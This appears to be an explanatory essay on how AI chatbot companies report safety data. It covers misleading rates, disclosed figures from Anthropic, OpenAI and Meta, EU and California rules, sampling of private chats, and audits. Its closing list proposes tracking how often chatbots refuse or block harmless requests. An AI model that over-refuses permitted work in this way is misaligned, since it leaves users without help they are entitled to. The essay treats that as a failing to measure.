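Suppose a company launches a homework helper in the summer, which brings in a great many short, harmless conversations.

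| Invented figures | Spring | Summer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 12 million | +20% |
| Conversations | 200 million | 400 million | +100% |
| Requests for harmful material | 100,000 | 120,000 | +20% |
| Harmful answers shown | 2,000 | 3,000 | **+50%** |
| Per million conversations | 10 | 7.5 | **−25%** |
| Per million users | 200 | 250 | **+25%** |
| Per 100 harmful requests | 2 | 2.5 | **+25%** |

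The company could correctly announce that harmful answers had fallen by a quarter, and a critic could correctly reply that they had risen by half. The last row is the most useful for judging the safeguards, and it shows that they got worse. The homework helper masked this by adding 200 million conversations in which hardly anyone asked for anything dangerous.

The last row can mislead too, because the company can count only the harmful requests it recognises. If a new classifier finds thousands of crude requests that the model was already refusing, the rate will fall even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. A company that publishes only one rate can choose whichever looks best, so it should publish the raw counts as well.

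### What the companies publish now

The table compares the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish regularly with Meta's figures for its social networks. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures cover January to June 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta's social networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 11.4 million | No total on its transparency page | Counts for some kinds of abuse, such as fake accounts |
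| Appeals | 398,000, with 42,000 bans overturned | No total on its transparency page | Appeals and restorations by policy |
| Reports to NCMEC | 15,079 | 126,597 | Over 2.6 million in the last quarter of 2025 |
| Government requests for data | Separate half-yearly reports | 620 without content, 146 for content, 28 emergencies | 374,516 in the first half of 2025 |
| Cases of organised abuse | Selected case studies | Selected case studies | Selected case studies |
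| How common harm is in real use | No regular figure | No regular figure | Prevalence for several harms |
| Tests before a model's release | System cards | System cards | Not applicable |

Meta also runs a chatbot, but its headline figures for precision and prevalence cover only Facebook and Instagram.

OpenAI sent about eight times as many reports to NCMEC as Anthropic did, but the difference doesn't show that ChatGPT is more dangerous than Claude or that OpenAI is more careful than Anthropic. ChatGPT can make pictures, which gives people a reason to upload them, and the companies may scan different things. Neither company gives the number of conversations or uploaded files alongside its report count, so readers can't work out a rate. The 516 reports Runway sent in 2025 are also hard to judge on their own.

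The totals also contain smaller discrepancies. Anthropic divides its reports into hash matches, classifier finds and other cases, but these add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of its total. OpenAI lists fewer pieces of content (126,226) than reports, so at least 371 reports seem to have involved no file. Those reports might concern text, but the page doesn't explain the difference.

Anthropic discloses more about bans and appeals, though it doesn't break down its bans by reason. OpenAI's page itself gives more detail about police requests. It separates requests for conversation content from requests for other data, such as account details.

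The number of government requests mostly reflects official interest in a service's users, and secrecy limits what companies can publish about those requests. In the first half of 2025, 77.3% of US requests to Meta came with an order not to tell the user. Anthropic could report the number of national security demands it received in 2024 only as a range of 0 to 99, and only after a year's delay.

System cards contain the most detail about harmful outputs, but their figures come from tests, not ordinary use. The figures depend heavily on the choice of prompts, as OpenAI's two results for the same image model showed, so a rival could report fewer harmful outputs by choosing easier prompts. System card figures are most useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same test.

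The closest thing to a prevalence measure for real conversations is the study of distorted beliefs among Claude's users. Anthropic could repeat that study every six months with the same method and publish the trend, because a single study can't show whether the company is reducing the problem.

### OpenAI's promised Community Safety Report

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI promised a Community Safety Report every six months, in the post where it disclosed its roughly 200 police referrals. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, OpenAI plans to explain how its systems detect and respond to violence and other dangers, describe changes to its policies and safeguards, and include anonymised examples with "relevant data".

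OpenAI hasn't specified which data it will report. Rijo notes that the company made no commitment to publish referrals by country, account bans, the number of chats ended automatically or the error rate of its system for estimating users' ages. That leaves OpenAI free to choose its measures after seeing the results.

Rijo criticized OpenAI for publishing the referral count without a baseline. That criticism also covers the number of users and conversations behind the count, which OpenAI left out. The first report may supply some of this, but its figures begin in July. OpenAI announced its looser test for calling the police in February, so those figures can't show whether the change led to more referrals. OpenAI should add figures from before the change, even if they are less complete.

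A separate count of what happened after each referral would be more informative than a longer list of referrals. Police won't always tell a company whether a person was dangerous, and an arrest doesn't prove that the person was. But OpenAI could at least record how often police said they could identify the user, how often they asked for more information and how often they told the company it had made a mistake.

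### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already required transparency reports for some features of chatbots. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* covers ChatGPT Search, and Anthropic has reported on certain features of Claude.ai. Both companies filled in standard EU templates, which are meant to help readers compare companies. These reports can still miss most of what people do with a chatbot. For example, Anthropic's report describes blocking web addresses, which matters for search but not for a private conversation that doesn't use the web.

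On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which placed it under the Act's strictest rules. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). OpenAI has until the end of December to comply. It must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, undergo independent audits every year and give approved researchers access to data.

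It is unsettled whether those duties cover ordinary conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million figure includes only users of ChatGPT's search function. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. That seems the sensible reading, since a user who moves from a medical question to a web search and back may not notice the change. An audit limited to answers that used search would leave out many of the conversations discussed in the lawsuits against OpenAI.

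Enforcement may be slow. The Commission fined the shopping site Temu €200 million for failing to assess risks from illegal products, but it took almost two years after designating the site to do so. At that pace, it would make its first decision about ChatGPT in the summer of 2028.

California has a narrower reporting duty for companion chatbots, described in Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). From 1 July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service and how they deal with users' suicidal thoughts. The report can't contain information that identifies users.

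The referral count is a poor measure of safety. ChatGPT suggested at least a hundred times that Adam Raine seek help. If each suggestion had pointed him to a crisis service, all of them would have counted towards the annual total, and the report would not have shown that he had died. The total also doesn't distinguish between one person who ignores a hundred referrals and a hundred people who each get one.

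An earlier draft of the law would have required more useful numbers. According to the California Legislature's analysis of that draft, operators would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, and to undergo regular outside audits. The second count would have been especially valuable because it measures what the company's own system did. But a company with a weak detector would have reported fewer cases than a company with a good one.

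California lawmakers have also passed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, and sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. The bill would require companion chatbot operators to assess risks to children every year and undergo independent audits. The audit reports would be confidential, but the attorney general would publish an annual report about them starting in 2028 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

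### How to sample private conversations

A company can't always produce a prevalence figure, even if a law demands one. Sampling works well for common problems. If one medical answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, a random sample of 100,000 answers should include about 100 with such errors, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. Doctors couldn't read all 100,000 answers in a week, but a model could mark the doubtful ones, and doctors could check those and some of the rest.

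Random sampling works badly for rare dangers. In the earlier example, a company has 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them from people seriously planning an attack. If its staff read 10,000 random conversations, they will probably find none of the 100. They could then say with 95% confidence only that there were fewer than about 3,000 such conversations that day, which is 30 times the true number.

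The company can get a better estimate by sampling flagged conversations separately from the rest. In that example, the classifier flagged about 10,090 conversations, of which 90 were real cases. If staff read a random 2,000 of them, they should find about 18 real cases and could estimate that the flagged set contains 90, give or take about 40.

That still reveals almost nothing about the ten cases the classifier missed, because they are hidden among nearly 10 million others. Labeling everything with a second model doesn't solve this, because its false alarms would vastly outnumber the ten cases. For dangers this rare, a company should publish its confirmed cases, admit that it doesn't know the total, and test its classifier on realistic conversations written for the purpose.

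Sampling also reduces users' privacy somewhat. A random sample of chats would include confessions, medical questions and marital arguments from people who have done nothing wrong. Software can remove names before anyone reads the text, but a detailed account of someone's illness or job may still identify them. A system like Clio, which works from summaries, protects privacy better but makes it harder for a human to check whether the model classified a conversation correctly.

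If a business customer has zero data retention, the AI company can't sample its conversations afterwards, so the company would have to judge each conversation as it happens or exclude that customer. The company should publish how much of its traffic it excluded. Otherwise its rate could improve simply because its riskiest customers had moved to zero retention.

### What auditors and researchers could check

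Readers of a transparency report have to trust the company's sample, its labels and its arithmetic. Meta disclosed that a bug had more than doubled its false positives very briefly in late 2025. It deserves credit for that, but outsiders couldn't have found the bug from the published totals. An auditor with access to the underlying records could look for such failures, check that the company drew its sample at random and have other people relabel part of it.

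An auditor could do the same work for chats if a small team read them under strict confidentiality. The auditor could publish how often its reviewers disagreed with the company's without quoting any conversation. Users might reasonably object to another stranger reading their messages, so the sample should be no larger than the calculation requires.

Vykhrest wants companies to publish detailed test results, including failures and problems they didn't fully fix, alongside incident reports and outside evaluations. She argues that failures will leak if companies don't disclose them. That is a good reason for a company to be candid about problems it expects journalists to find. The argument is weaker for private chats, where a failure may leave no evidence outside the company, so audits matter more there.

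Independent researchers can ask questions the company didn't think of or would prefer to avoid. Under the DSA, approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. But access has been slow to develop. Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and researchers had withdrawn six of them.

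The Act also gives a wider group of researchers, including those at nonprofits, a right to publicly accessible data. That right is much less useful for studying a private chatbot, because little is public beyond its answers to the researcher's own questions.

A company could help researchers without handing over the chats. A researcher could write a classifier, and the company could run it on its own machines and return only totals for large groups. The company would have to let an auditor confirm that it ran the classifier on the right conversations. Users could also volunteer their own histories, though people who agree probably differ from those with something to hide.

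### The smallest useful set of measures

A good report could be quite short. Totals of blocked answers and refusals can go, and so can the share of problems found before a report. To let outsiders compare companies, each one would need to publish these figures every six months:

- The number of users and conversations, and the share of conversations it couldn't sample.
- For a few common harms, the estimated rate of harmful answers that users actually saw, with the margin of error and the written rule that labellers applied.
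- The rate at which it refused or blocked harmless requests, taken from the same sample so that a company can't improve one number by quietly worsening the other.
- Bans by reason, and the share that reviewers found to be wrong when they checked a random selection.
- Reports to NCMEC and the police, divided by how the company found each case, with the number that the recipient could use.

Sampling can't measure the rarest dangers, so an outside body would also have to test every company's system with the same unpublished prompts. It would need to replace the prompts regularly, or developers could train their models to pass the test.

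The companies would have to agree on what counts as a user, a conversation and a harmful answer. That is tedious work, but OpenAI and Anthropic already fill in common EU templates for parts of their services. Regulators could extend those templates to ordinary chats and require companies to recalculate the previous period's figures whenever they change a definition or method.
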